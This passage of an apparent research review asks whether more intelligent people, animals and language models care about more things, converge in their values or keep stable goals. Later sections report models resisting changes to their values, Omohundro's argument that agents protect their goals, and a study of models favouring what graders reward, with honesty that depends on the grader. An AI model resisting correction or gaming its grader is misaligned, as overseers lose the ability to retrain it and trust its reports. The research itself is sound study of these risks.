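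If intelligence alone changed people's values in this way, we would expect some sign of it at age 17, or among bright people who skipped college. The results fit better with the idea that intelligent students absorb more of what their professors teach. The researchers also suggest that intelligent people may be better at noticing which opinions are prestigious. In either case, a college with very traditional teachers might make its brightest students more traditional. It would be useful to test this.

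The study doesn't establish that college caused the change. People who skip college often marry and have children earlier, which may make them more traditional, and the brightest students may choose colleges with more progressive cultures. The participants were also mostly white people from one region of the United States.

The questionnaire is also a poor measure of how many things students care about. Its questions covered obscenity, religious authority and strict discipline for children. A student who becomes less traditional may stop caring about these things, and the questionnaire doesn't measure whether new concerns have replaced them.

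### Concern for animals and strangers

A more direct way to measure the breadth of moral concern is to ask people which beings they care about. In *Moral Expansiveness*, Crimston and colleagues (2016) asked people how much moral concern they thought was due to each of 30 entities, including relatives, foreigners, animals and plants. Scores varied widely, but the researchers mainly compared them with measures of empathy and values, so the results don't show whether intelligent people have wider moral concern.

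Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, studied speciesism, which is giving beings different moral worth because of their species. More speciesist people scored lower on actively open-minded thinking, the habit of looking for evidence against one's own beliefs. Some very intelligent people lack this habit. It may also come from the kind of upbringing or education that makes people concerned about animals.

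Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, found that people with higher cognitive test scores tended to endorse moral principles less strongly, including care, loyalty, respect for authority and purity. This is hard to reconcile with the view that intelligence simply enlarges concern, or that it replaces loyalty and purity with a stronger concern for others' welfare.

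Someone who rates the importance of loyalty and fairness at 3 out of 5 cares less about them than someone who rates both at 5, but the two principles may still affect both people's choices. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which raises their score on every principle. If less able people do this more often, their answering habits could be mistaken for a difference in values, just as careless choices can be mistaken for an aversion to risk.

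### Do abler voters have simpler opinions?

Political scientists have studied a related question, whether a few underlying dimensions can account for people's opinions on many issues. Stimson (1975), in *Belief Systems*, grouped American voters in the 1972 election by cognitive ability, which he estimated from their education and political knowledge. Among voters with higher estimated ability, positions on one issue better predicted positions on others, and the left-right scale accounted for more of their views.

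Abler voters may still care about as many things as other voters do, because the number of dimensions needed to describe a group's opinions depends on how its members differ, not on how many issues each member cares about. Suppose that in one group, everyone who supports higher taxes also supports legal abortion, and everyone who opposes one opposes the other. A single dimension describes the group's opinions, even though each member cares about two issues. In a second group, opinions about taxes and abortion are unrelated. We need two dimensions to describe this group, but its members also care about only two issues each.

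The tighter structure of abler voters' opinions may be a sign of coherence, if they work out those opinions from shared principles. They may also know the political parties' positions and adopt them as a package. We can't tell from Stimson's measure how much of the difference is due to ability, because education and political knowledge both teach people which opinions usually go together.

### Can people balance several values consistently?

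An agent with more concerns has more ways to contradict itself, but people can weigh at least a few moral values against one another with little inconsistency. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) asked 1,745 American adults how a country should end a war it was certain to win. The country could bomb the enemy's civilians, which would shorten the war and save soldiers on both sides. In one example, 6 million soldiers would die without bombing, while killing 4 million civilians would save nearly all of them. Participants could choose either extreme or something in between.

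Each participant judged 21 such scenarios, which varied in how many soldiers were at risk and how many each civilian death would save. The researchers treated civilian and soldier lives as two goods and each scenario as a budget, so they could test the judgments for violations of GARP. Stanovich blames people's inconsistency on how much context they consider, so we might expect participants who tried to balance both goods to contradict themselves often.

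About 71% of participants chose a compromise at least once, and most of them were still consistent. Depending on the version of the story, 58–64% of them had no GARP violations, and about 90% had seven or fewer out of a possible 152. Random answers typically produced 61. Participants who always chose the same extreme couldn't violate GARP, so giving weight to a second value did make some people less consistent, but the effect was small.

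The experiment also shows a third concern, who had consented to the war. Each participant answered the 21 scenarios again after the researchers changed which group had consented. On a scale where 0.5 means that civilians and soldiers count equally, participants gave civilians' lives an estimated average weight of 0.61 when neither group had wanted the war, 0.80 when the soldiers were volunteers, and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. Most participants who changed their answers still had no GARP violations within each version. Their changed answers don't necessarily show unstable preferences either, since they may have believed all along that volunteers accept more risk.

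Guzmán and colleagues didn't measure intelligence. But they argue that participants couldn't have stayed consistent through conscious reasoning, because that would have meant keeping track of up to 435 comparisons. They think people weigh moral values unconsciously, somewhat as the visual system processes a scene, and are aware only of the result. If so, balancing a few values may require little of what intelligence tests measure.

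This argument may underestimate conscious rules, since a participant who always went halfway between the extremes would make consistent choices if the options were spaced finely enough. But a halfway rule can't explain the whole pattern, because participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. The experiment was also fairly simple, with two kinds of lives and at most seven options per scenario. People might contradict themselves more often if they had to balance twenty concerns, and more intelligent people might then be better at staying consistent.

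### Diet and play in other animals

Researchers have to infer animals' preferences from their behavior. *The Evolution of Self-Control* (MacLean et al., 2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks in which they had to resist an obvious but mistaken response. In one task, food was visible inside a transparent tube, and the animal had to reach in from the side instead of straight toward the food. Species with larger brains generally did better. Among primates, species that ate a wider range of foods also did better, while the size of their social groups made no clear difference.

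A monkey that eats fruit, leaves, insects and eggs may want them all for the same reason, so a varied diet doesn't necessarily show broad preferences. The food buyer could likewise buy forty products only to keep its household fed as cheaply as possible. A species that eats only leaves might have more final preferences than the monkey if it also cared about company, grooming and its young. The link between varied diets and intelligence could also come from diet's effect on intelligence, since finding many kinds of food may favor animals that can ignore a tempting option and remember where to find a better one.

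Play is more promising evidence of final preferences, because animals often play without getting anything else for it. Rawls cites the play of children and animals in support of the Aristotelian Principle. He adds that monkeys, like people, seem to do some activities without an obvious reward and will even perform other tasks for the chance to do them. Play may have evolved because it helps young animals practice fighting or hunting, but that doesn't make an animal's preference for play instrumental, since a kitten can want to chase a string without wanting to become a better hunter.

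The link between play and brain size is inconsistent. Iwaniuk, Nelson and Pellis (2001), in *Do Big-Brained Animals Play More?*, compared mammals, accounting for body size. Play was more common in orders with relatively large brains, but they didn't find the same relationship among more closely related species. Other differences between the orders, such as how long the young depend on their parents, could therefore explain the overall trend. Playing more also doesn't necessarily mean caring about more things, since a young rat may spend hours on one kind of wrestling.

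### How to count what an agent cares about

There doesn't seem to be a direct test of whether more intelligent people or animals have more final preferences. To test this in people, researchers could vary one feature of a box of eggs at a time, while making sure that the feature didn't affect anything else the person cared about. They could then count the features that still changed each person's choices and compare that count with the person's intelligence score. Everyone would need the same information about each feature, so that people who already knew more about farming wouldn't seem to care more about it.

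Even this count could be misleading if more intelligent people make fewer mistakes. Suppose two people both prefer eggs from hens on pasture, but one chooses at random a tenth of the time and the other half the time. The first will pick the pasture eggs 95% of the time and the second 75%. If the researchers count the hens as a concern only when someone picks the pasture eggs at least nine times out of ten, they will detect that concern in the first person about 91% of the time and in the second about 24%. If both people had ten such concerns, the researchers would find about nine in the first person and two or three in the second. They would therefore have to estimate how often each person chooses at random before comparing how many things people care about.

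## Do more capable language models care about more things?

More capable language models distinguish more sharply between tasks, and they do more when free to do whatever they like. Both could be signs of broader preferences, but nobody seems to have counted how many things matter to each model and compared that number with its capability. Some evidence also suggests that models are becoming more alike, so each could care about more things while the range of preferences across all models shrinks.

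### Why breadth is hard to measure in a model

A model that is forced to choose will give an answer whether or not it cares about the question, so after enough questions any model will seem to have a view on everything. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models chose more decisively, and they interpret this as evidence that the models' preferences connect "a broader range of outcomes". But a model that cared only about how many people each outcome would help could still rank most of their 500 outcomes, from an asteroid strike to a fall in global poverty, and so have a preference between nearly every pair.

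A model's knowledge is also a poor guide to what it cares about, because an agent needn't care about everything it understands. Models learn from so much of what people have written that they can probably discuss far more things than they have preferences about.

A good test would vary one feature at a time, as it would for people, but it would also need to let the model decline. A model whose utility is 2 for writing a poem and 1 for sorting a list will choose the poem. It will also choose the poem if the utilities are −1 and −2, although it would rather do neither. *Social Priors* (2026) describes an experiment that adds an option to opt out and sets its utility at zero, so a positive utility means that the model would rather do the task than opt out. Allowing "no preference" as an answer would also show whether the model cares which of two tasks it gets.

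The same experiment varies who benefits from a task. In some versions a user needs the result, in others the model does the task for its own interest, and in others no one will read the result. If a model chooses to write poems only when a user needs one, it is probably doing so to help the user. If it still chooses to write them when no one will read them, it is more likely to want to write poems for their own sake.

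The test should also require models to give something up for what they prefer. A shopper might choose eggs from well-kept hens when they cost the same as other eggs, but refuse to pay a cent more for them. If every preference like this counted as a concern, almost any agent would seem to care about many things. Researchers could instead increase what a model must give up, count how many concerns still affect its choices, and check whether more capable models keep more of them.

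### Separating tedium from length

Wang and colleagues made models carry out the tasks they chose, but didn't charge them for their choices. One experiment tested whether models avoid tedious work. Three tasks were tedious: converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, converting numbers to Roman numerals, and sorting words alphabetically. The other three were creative: writing crossword clues, metaphors, and joke expansions of acronyms.

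In each trial, a model chose between two amounts of the same task, one twice as large as the other. For example, it might choose between 20 and 40 temperature conversions and then do the number it chose. The choices ranged from 5 versus 10 items to 80 versus 160. Metaphors take longer to write, so those choices ranged from 1 versus 2 to 16 versus 32. Each model faced 900 of these choices.

A model that often picks 20 conversions over 40 may dislike conversions, or it may just prefer to write less. Comparing 20 conversions with 20 crossword clues wouldn't settle this, because the clues take more words. The researchers therefore compared tasks at the same length, measured in tokens (the words and parts of words that a model writes, including any reasoning before its answer). For each model and task, they fitted the curve

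P(chooses the shorter version) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × log₂ T))

where T is the average number of tokens in the shorter version. The number b shows how the choice changes each time the length doubles, and a moves the whole curve up or down. When a + b × log₂ T is 0, the model picks the shorter version half the time. When it is 2, the model does so 88% of the time.

They then averaged each curve over the range of lengths the model usually produced, and subtracted the average for creative tasks from the average for tedious ones. If a model picks the shorter version 80% of the time for tedious tasks and 50% of the time for creative tasks of the same length, the gap is 0.3. If a model only favored shorter outputs, it would pick them equally often for both kinds of work, and the gap would be about zero.

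More capable models tended to have larger gaps. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the correlation between the gap and the intelligence index was 0.83, though with so few models, the data are compatible with anything from about 0.37 to 0.96. The more capable of these models chose tedious work less often and creative work more often. Among the nine that never reason, the correlation was 0.58, which could be due to chance, and the trend came mainly from avoiding tedious work. With other measures of capability, the correlation for the reasoning models ranged from 0.50 to 0.90.

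The three tedious tasks also differ from writing metaphors in that they have right answers. The instructions told models not to show any working, and sorting 160 words that way is harder than sorting 80. A more capable model might therefore avoid the longer list because it expects to make a mistake. To check this, researchers could add creative tasks that a model can fail, such as writing sentences of exactly twelve words, and tedious tasks that it would rarely get wrong.

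Even if the models really were avoiding tedium, the trend would be evidence of only one concern. If the least capable models ignore tedium altogether, then more capable ones care about at least one more thing, but if every model minds tedium a little, an existing concern is getting stronger with capability.

Tedium could still be useful for measuring other concerns, because models avoid it when they can. Researchers could offer the food buyer a choice between ordering ordinary eggs immediately and ordering eggs from well-kept hens after doing 40 temperature conversions. The number of conversions the model accepts would be a rough measure of its concern for the hens. That number would be less informative for a model that doesn't mind conversions, so researchers would have to measure each model's dislike of tedium first.

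### What models do with free time

Wang and colleagues also asked each of the 20 models to write 20 pieces on subjects of its choice. Another language model labeled the tone of 336 of the 400 pieces (84%) "contemplative". The next most common label, "whimsical", applied to 19. The subjects varied more than the tone. Memory was the most common with 38 pieces, followed by attention with 28, though many of the others were similar, such as silence, stillness and the ordinary.

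The models differed more when they had tools. In another 400 sessions, the researchers gave them a terminal and web access for up to ten turns and told them they had some free time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical pictures, such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models covered more distinct topics within a session, with a correlation of 0.56.

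This result comes closest to linking capability with breadth, but there are simpler explanations. More capable models also used more turns (a correlation of 0.66) and made more tool calls (0.65), so they had more chances to touch on a new topic. Some of the weaker models had trouble using the tools and quit early, which could limit the range of topics they covered regardless of their preferences.

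Counting topics within a session can also be a misleading measure of breadth. Suppose one model looks up comets, fractals and birds in every session, and another looks up one new topic each time. The first model has the higher count in every session, but after 20 sessions it has covered three topics and the second has covered 20.

Free writing may reveal a model's preferences, or it may just be what a model produces when it has no instructions. To find out, the researchers took the models' free writing and had a language model invent casual questions that the writing might answer, such as what is so special about fungi. They mixed 20 of these "leisure" questions with 180 real questions from Quora, and nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to every other kind. The models therefore tended to choose subjects similar to those in their free writing even when they had alternatives.

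However, the models may have chosen these questions because they were easy to answer. The questions came from text the same models had written, so good answers were close to what the models would write anyway. And a strong preference for one kind of question is weak evidence of how many other things a model wants.

### Which features of a task matter

Another part of the study comes closer to counting the things models care about. Wang and colleagues labeled 514 questions on 15 features, such as how well written a question was and how much expertise it required, and estimated how each feature affected the models' choices. With the other features held constant, the models would choose a question that allowed a very helpful answer over one that didn't about 76% of the time. They would avoid a question whose honest answer the asker probably wouldn't like about 86% of the time, and an explicitly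 obscene one about 94% of the time.

So several features matter to these models at once. But the paper doesn't report how the number of features that affect a model's choices correlates with its capability. Counting those features would also require accounting for differences in noise between models, as it would between people.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published results on a wider range of tasks. *Task Preferences*, a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this was the first Claude model with a clear preference for tasks that gave it more autonomy. It also had the strongest preference for difficult tasks of any model tested. These results were correlations, so if the harder tasks also gave the model more autonomy, its preference for difficulty could explain part of its apparent preference for autonomy.

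Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) uses a better method. The company wrote families of tasks that differed in one respect, such as harmfulness, difficulty or stakes, then measured how often a model chose each version over a fixed set of other tasks. All the Claude models preferred less harmful tasks. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 also preferred tasks that called for invention and tasks that let them shape the outcome, while the other models largely lacked these preferences. Mythos 5.1 also slightly preferred choosing its own methods, even when the result would be the same.

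The list of concerns seems to be getting longer, which is probably the best evidence that newer models have broader preferences. But the evidence covers a few models from one company, and the company chose which features to vary. A model could have lost interest in something that nobody tested. For example, in Anthropic's separate ranking of 3,640 tasks, inventing languages was among the favorites of Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and Mythos 5, but not of Mythos 5.1, which was drawn more to urgent requests.

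The trend doesn't follow capability closely either. Mythos 5.1 and Sonnet 5 preferred high-stakes tasks more strongly than Opus 5 and Mythos 5 did, although Sonnet is a cheaper line than Opus. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the next version's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and wrote that its model welfare assessment "contained few surprises".

Anthropic also asked models to choose between a change in their own circumstances, such as being able to end conversations, and being more helpful or less harmful to users. Mythos 5.1 almost never accepted more harm to users than a brief annoyance. It gave up some helpfulness in 25% of trades, compared with 14–41% for other Claude models. When Anthropic left out responses in which the model reasoned that the change would benefit users, the figure fell to 13%. Mythos 5.1 may therefore have often chosen changes in its own circumstances as a way to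 help people. A model's written reasons may not be its real ones, but a count of final preferences would need this kind of check.

### Are models becoming more alike?

As with voters, how many things each model cares about is separate from how much the models differ from one another. Greater capability could therefore broaden each model's preferences while making the models more alike.

Mazeika and colleagues report that models' utilities become more similar as the models get larger. Wang and colleagues found that their 20 models largely agreed about which kinds of questions they preferred, with a median correlation of 0.79 between two models' rankings of the ten categories. The models liked explaining concepts and disliked recommending products and making ethical judgments. They agreed less about work assignments. The median correlation between rankings of nine industries was 0.53, and a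 few pairs hardly agreed at all. The stronger models tended to agree with other strong models, and the weaker ones with other weak models. This could mean that capability changes what models prefer, or that developers trained the two groups differently.

Different models also write similar responses. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They scored the similarity of two responses using software that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Identical texts would score 1. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

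These scores exaggerate the sameness. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, note that two answers to the same request will look similar even if their ideas differ, because they share a topic and a format. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20–32% still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains. In new tests with 15 models, about 80% of responses about time still compared it to a river, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics. Changing the instructions also made the responses more diverse, so the models can give more varied answers than they usually do.

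Neither paper compares the models with people answering the same requests. Similar writing is also only weak evidence of similar preferences, since two people can compare time to a river and still want different things from life.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, studied the choices of both people and language models. They turned 3,000 advice requests from Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions in which each answer expressed a different value, such as security, tradition or concern for others. They calculated how often each of ten models chose each of ten values. The correlation was 0.99 or higher for every pair of models, but ranged from −0.79 to 0.98 between pairs of people.

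Sample size explains part of that contrast. Each person answered about 107 questions, so chance would typically shift the share of their answers expressing a given value by about 3 percentage points. Each model answered 15,000, which reduces the typical shift to about a quarter of a point. People would look more alike if they answered as many questions as the models did, though chance probably can't explain correlations as low as −0.79.

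Matching totals can also hide disagreement. If two food buyers each choose the cheapest eggs half the time, their totals will match even if they never do so in the same week. Language models also wrote the answers to the multiple-choice questions. If the answers about helping others were usually better advice than the answers about gaining power, any sensible adviser would get similar totals. The average person's totals did correlate with the models' at 0.99.

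The models made similar choices, but the values they claimed were a poor guide to those choices. Huang and colleagues also gave them a standard questionnaire about their values, and most models answered it similarly. However, the values a model claimed had an average correlation of only 0.32 with the values it chose in the scenarios, compared with 0.41 for people. Counting the things models claim to value could therefore give a badly wrong measure of how broad their values are.

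### Shared data, training or capability?

Developers train their models on many of the same texts, which could give the models similar preferences. Jiang and colleagues list shared data and training on text written by other models as possible causes, but they can't confirm either because companies keep the details secret. The close match between the models and the average person in Huang and colleagues' study fits the shared-data explanation. Shared data could also explain why larger models converge. If larger models learn the patterns in much the same data more accurately, they will have more similar preferences.

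Training after this first stage could have a similar effect. Developers teach models to act as helpful assistants, and several companies aim for roughly the same character. Jiang and colleagues found that the programs used to grade responses predicted people's ratings less accurately when people disagreed about which response was better. Graders that reward a single consensus on quality would push models toward the same answers.

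*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) gives direct evidence that a model's preferences depend on the character, or persona, it adopts. It describes a signal inside two models that predicts which tasks they will choose. The signal is normally lower for harmful tasks than for harmless ones, but the order reverses when the model plays an evil character. In one of the models, altering the signal could also change which task the model completed. If a model can play many characters with different preferences, a test of its usual character measures only that character's preferences.

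Wang and colleagues doubt that training explains all of the models' preferences. The models avoided tedious work, even though companies want them to do it for customers. They were also trained to answer real people's questions, yet they preferred leisure questions. But training can have unintended effects. A model that learns from human writing to play a thoughtful, educated assistant may also pick up the tastes that books usually give such people, including a dislike of drudgery and a fondness for essays about memory.

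If capability itself broadened preferences, we would expect larger models to respond to more features of a task than smaller ones with the same data and training, and we would expect some sign of this before the models learned to play an assistant. Wang and colleagues had no access to models at that stage, and the Claude models differ in training as well as capability. For now, shared data and training seem the better explanation for why models have similar preferences. Capability may well explain why their choices are sharper, since the same trend appears across models from ten providers, but sharper choices don't require broader preferences.

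## How learning, reflection and further training can change what an agent wants

An agent's wants can change when it learns that it was wrong about the world, when it reflects on what it wants, or when someone trains it further. But a capable agent has a reason to resist changes to its final goals. Newer language models tend to stick to an assigned goal better than older ones, but training can change a model's preferences without making it smarter. This makes it hard to attribute either stability or change to intelligence.

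### When a goal no longer fits the world

An agent's goals usually refer to the categories it uses to describe the world. If it replaces those categories with better ones, it may no longer know what its goals mean. Peter de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology is the agent's model of what the world contains. He imagines an agent that has to keep a place at a certain temperature, which it understands as a certain movement of atoms. When it learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined, it can no longer work out from its goal what to do.

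De Blanc's solution is to translate each state in the new model into states in the old one. Suppose the old model has only two states, warm and cold, with utilities of 1 and 0. The new model adds a third, mild. If mild matches warm with a weight of 0.7 and cold with a weight of 0.3, its utility is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

De Blanc chooses the weights by looking for translations in both directions that let each model imitate the other. The agent takes a state in the new model, translates it into the old one, uses the old model to predict what some action would do, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models' predictions of what the agent will sense should also match as closely as possible. A program then searches for the weights that minimize the total mismatch.

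He tried this on an agent that thought it was in a corridor with four positions and wanted to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then found out that the corridor had five positions. The program matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, and split the middle position about equally between the old second and third positions. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and every other position got 0, as most people would expect.

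Other translations are possible, though. The program reached different answers from different starting points, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. He describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. A deeper problem is that the old utilities don't show why the agent wanted an outcome. If it wanted warmth to stop the pipes from freezing, mild is as good as warm and should have a utility of 1. If it wanted warmth for someone's comfort, mild might warrant only 0.4. The agent preferred warm to cold in either case, so its past choices can't show which utility is right.

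The food buyer could face the same problem if it prefers free-range eggs and then learns that some free-range hens seldom go outside. It could keep buying eggs with the label, look for farms where the hens do go outside, or look for the healthiest hens. All three fit its earlier purchases, so it is unclear which would count as keeping the same preference. A buyer that never learned about farming would not have to choose, so greater intelligence may cause more of these crises, although it may also help an agent resolve them.

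An agent could avoid the problems that changes in its model of the world create for its goals by caring only about its own inputs, such as a reward signal, because those stay the same whatever it believes about the world. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about the world, and an agent that cares only about a signal may try to manipulate it.

### Would reflection lead everyone to the same desires?

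An agent can also change what it wants by checking the beliefs behind its wants. If the food buyer learns that freezing doesn't destroy vitamins, it may start buying frozen vegetables. This would change only an instrumental preference.

The philosopher Michael Smith thinks reflection can change an agent's desires much more. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that all fully rational agents would have the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. A fully rational agent, in his sense, has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes making its desires more unified. Smith allows for differences in taste by treating them as part of an agent's circumstances. A wine drinker has a reason to go to a wine bar that a beer drinker lacks, but Smith would expect fully rational agents to agree about where each should go. His evidence is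 that moral argument tends to bring people to agreement, as it has on slavery.

David Sobel replied in *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999) that Smith hadn't given good reasons to expect convergence. Reflection might fail to produce it. Suppose the food buyer cares about the suffering of hens but not of fish, and can find no difference that justifies this. It could make its desires more unified by starting to care about fish or by ceasing to care about hens. Its choice may depend on how much it cared about hens to begin with, so two buyers could reflect equally well and end up further apart. The agreement about slavery is also weak evidence about rational agents in general, because the people who came to agree were all human and shared a good deal of history.

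Smith could answer that caring about fish is better justified and that a fully rational agent would see this. Full rationality would then require more than the skill at prediction and planning that Bostrom calls intelligence. An agent could have that skill without its desires converging with anyone else's, so Smith's claim doesn't conflict with the orthogonality thesis.

Agents that approve their own changes can end up far apart, as one small experiment shows. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a 2-billion-parameter language model answer questions, mostly about itself, and rate each answer from 0 to 9 without any criteria. Training then used those ratings as rewards. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same questions in the same order. Some produced models that claimed to have humanlike feelings, one produced a party loyalist, and another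 produced incoherent strings of hyphenated words. Zhong calls the work a toy project, and a tiny model rating its own answers is a poor substitute for rational reflection, but the results clearly show that self-approval isn't enough for convergence.

### Why a capable agent might protect its goals

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a rational agent will usually try to keep its utility function, because it judges any change by its current one. Suppose the food buyer wants healthy meals. It expects to provide 300 of them next year if it keeps this goal, and 100 if someone makes it want cheap meals instead. Although it would be satisfied with cheap food after the change, it judges the change by its current goal and so sees only a loss of 200 healthy meals. Bostrom reached the same conclusion about final goals.

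Omohundro and Bostrom both allow for exceptions. Omohundro points out that an agent might benefit from wanting revenge for its own sake, since this would make its threats more credible. Bostrom adds that an agent might change its goals so that others will trust it, or because it has preferences about its goals, like a person who wants to become more compassionate.

This argument only partly conflicts with Smith's. Correcting a false belief helps an agent achieve its final goals, so the agent has no reason to resist the correction. The conflict arises if the food buyer expects further reflection to make it stop caring about hens. A buyer that cares only about hens should then avoid reflecting, while an equally intelligent buyer that also wants its goals to be ones it would endorse after careful thought may go ahead. An agent in an ontological crisis has a different problem, because it can't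 protect its old goal until it decides what that goal means in its new model of the world.

There is some evidence that language models object to changes in their values. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about futures in which their own values would be different, and larger models were less willing to accept substantial changes. That fits Omohundro's prediction, but the models were only choosing between descriptions. The larger models also had more decisive preferences in general, which would make them object more to having those preferences reversed. In an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), cited in *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), models sometimes acted to prevent changes to their values without being told to.

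### Do more intelligent people keep the same preferences?

Few studies seem to have measured people's intelligence and also tested their values or preferences more than once. The British studies of bright children compared childhood test scores only with adult attitudes, so they can't show how much those attitudes changed. The Minnesota study did follow attitudes over time, and found that more intelligent participants moved further from traditional views only if they went to college.

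More intelligent people's attitudes were less stable than other people's in one environment and about as stable in another. This is some evidence that intelligence alone doesn't keep people's values fixed, but it comes from one study of one set of attitudes.

Retests can also make careless people's preferences look less stable than they are. Suppose two people both prefer a gamble to a sure payment and never change their minds, but because of errors one takes the gamble 95% of the time and the other 75%. If each answers the question twice, a year apart, the first has about a 90% chance of giving the same answer both times, and the second about 62%.

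### One model, several characters

A language model's preferences depend on the character it plays. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg and colleagues found that an evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with those of the model's usual assistant character. The evil character's preferences were therefore almost unrelated to the assistant's, not the reverse of them.

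Even so, the characters seem to share some of the mechanisms behind their preferences. The researchers' probe for the assistant's preferences made predictions that had a correlation of 0.243 with the evil character's utilities. If the probe had detected only what the assistant likes, that correlation should have been no higher than −0.146. The probe's readings also tracked much smaller changes, such as the shift in the model's choices about cheese-related tasks when a prompt described the model as adoring cheese.

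When the researchers strengthened the signal on one of two tasks and weakened it on the other, Gemma 3 27B picked the first task about 99% of the time, compared with about 1% when they did the reverse. The same method had no comparable effect on the larger Qwen 3.5 122B. A probe trained on Qwen's usual character also failed to predict the preferences of a version that the researchers had trained to be a sadist. The researchers suggest that larger models may keep their characters' preferences more separate, but two models from different companies aren't enough to establish a trend.

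An agent may favor different values even if its character has not changed. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) tested four models on the same dilemmas, first as multiple-choice questions and then as tasks to carry out with tools. The models favored noticeably different values in the two formats.

Whether this counts as instability depends on whether we treat the model or the character it is playing as the agent. An actor who plays a miser one day and a philanthropist the next hasn't changed their mind about money. Similarly, each of a model's characters might have stable preferences while the model that plays them all does not. Someone who has to predict what the model will do can rely on those preferences only while it stays in the same character.

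### Do stronger models drift from their goals?

A model may also depart from a goal gradually during a long task, which researchers call goal drift. Arike and colleagues studied this by having four models manage a simulated stock portfolio. Each model received instructions to pursue a goal, such as maximizing profits, and then received messages favoring a competing goal, such as cutting emissions. Some of these messages were emails from unhappy investors, but none ordered the model to change its goal.

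The drift score is the drop, under pressure, in the share of its budget that a model spends on stocks that suit its goal. A drop from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. The stronger models drifted more when the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored over 0.9, while the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

The stronger models may have drifted because they were better at noticing what people seemed to want. The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. If a model's final preference is to help the people at the fund, emails asking for lower emissions give it a reason to change its investments without changing that preference. Telling the models that profit was their only goal reduced drift in all four, with the largest relative reduction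 in the two stronger ones.

In this test, the stronger models were better at returning to their main goal of cutting emissions after temporarily pursuing profits. Sonnet went back to buying low-emission stocks even after 64 simulated quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens of text, although it didn't always sell all the stocks it already held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters.

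Arike and colleagues conclude that a model tends to imitate the pattern of its previous behavior, though they consider the evidence only suggestive. When they replaced the first phase with one long, meaningless message, most of the drift disappeared, so the models didn't seem to be simply forgetting their instructions. When they replaced the models' earlier actions with random strings, the models drifted more as the number of strings grew.

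In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the newer models showed practically no drift over 30 steps, while GPT-4o mini drifted under the same instructions. But the newer models were less reliable when they took over a portfolio from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3 235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

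In another test, the researchers changed the instructed goal from profits to emissions halfway through. Qwen3 235B and Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning usually kept pursuing profits. Imitating past behavior could explain this as well. It would make a model look stable when its goal stays the same, easily led when it inherits another model's mistakes, and stubborn when its instructions change.

Newer models drift less under pressure, but capability doesn't explain all the differences between models. GPT-5 mini, a small model, resisted inherited drift better than Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that the developers' training matters too. Some of what the researchers count as drift looks more like decision error. Several models recognized the right goal and bought the right new stocks, but failed to sell the ones they already held.

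Drift may not keep growing as a conversation gets longer. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that it leveled off, and that reminding the model of its goal lowered the level. As an illustration, suppose each turn removes 20% of the existing drift and adds 0.1. Drift will rise toward 0.5, where the amount removed equals the amount added. If reminders cut the amount added to 0.05, drift will settle at 0.25.

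### How training changes a model's motives

Drift happens while a model is working, but further training can change its preferences across all tasks. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The result can differ from what the developers intended. For example, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level during training learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there.

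A language model might similarly learn to do whatever it thinks its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a test for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They trained two copies of a model on different invented documents. The first copy's documents described graders who reward a compact way of writing loops in computer code and developers who prefer the ordinary way. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy uses the compact form 70% of the time and the second 40%, the model favors the grader by 30 percentage points. Both sets of documents covered both styles, so exposure to a style alone can't explain the difference.

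The researchers applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. Later versions tended to side with the grader more. When the documents set users against developers, the gap stayed small. The later version's honesty also depended more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one task, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish only by breaking that promise.

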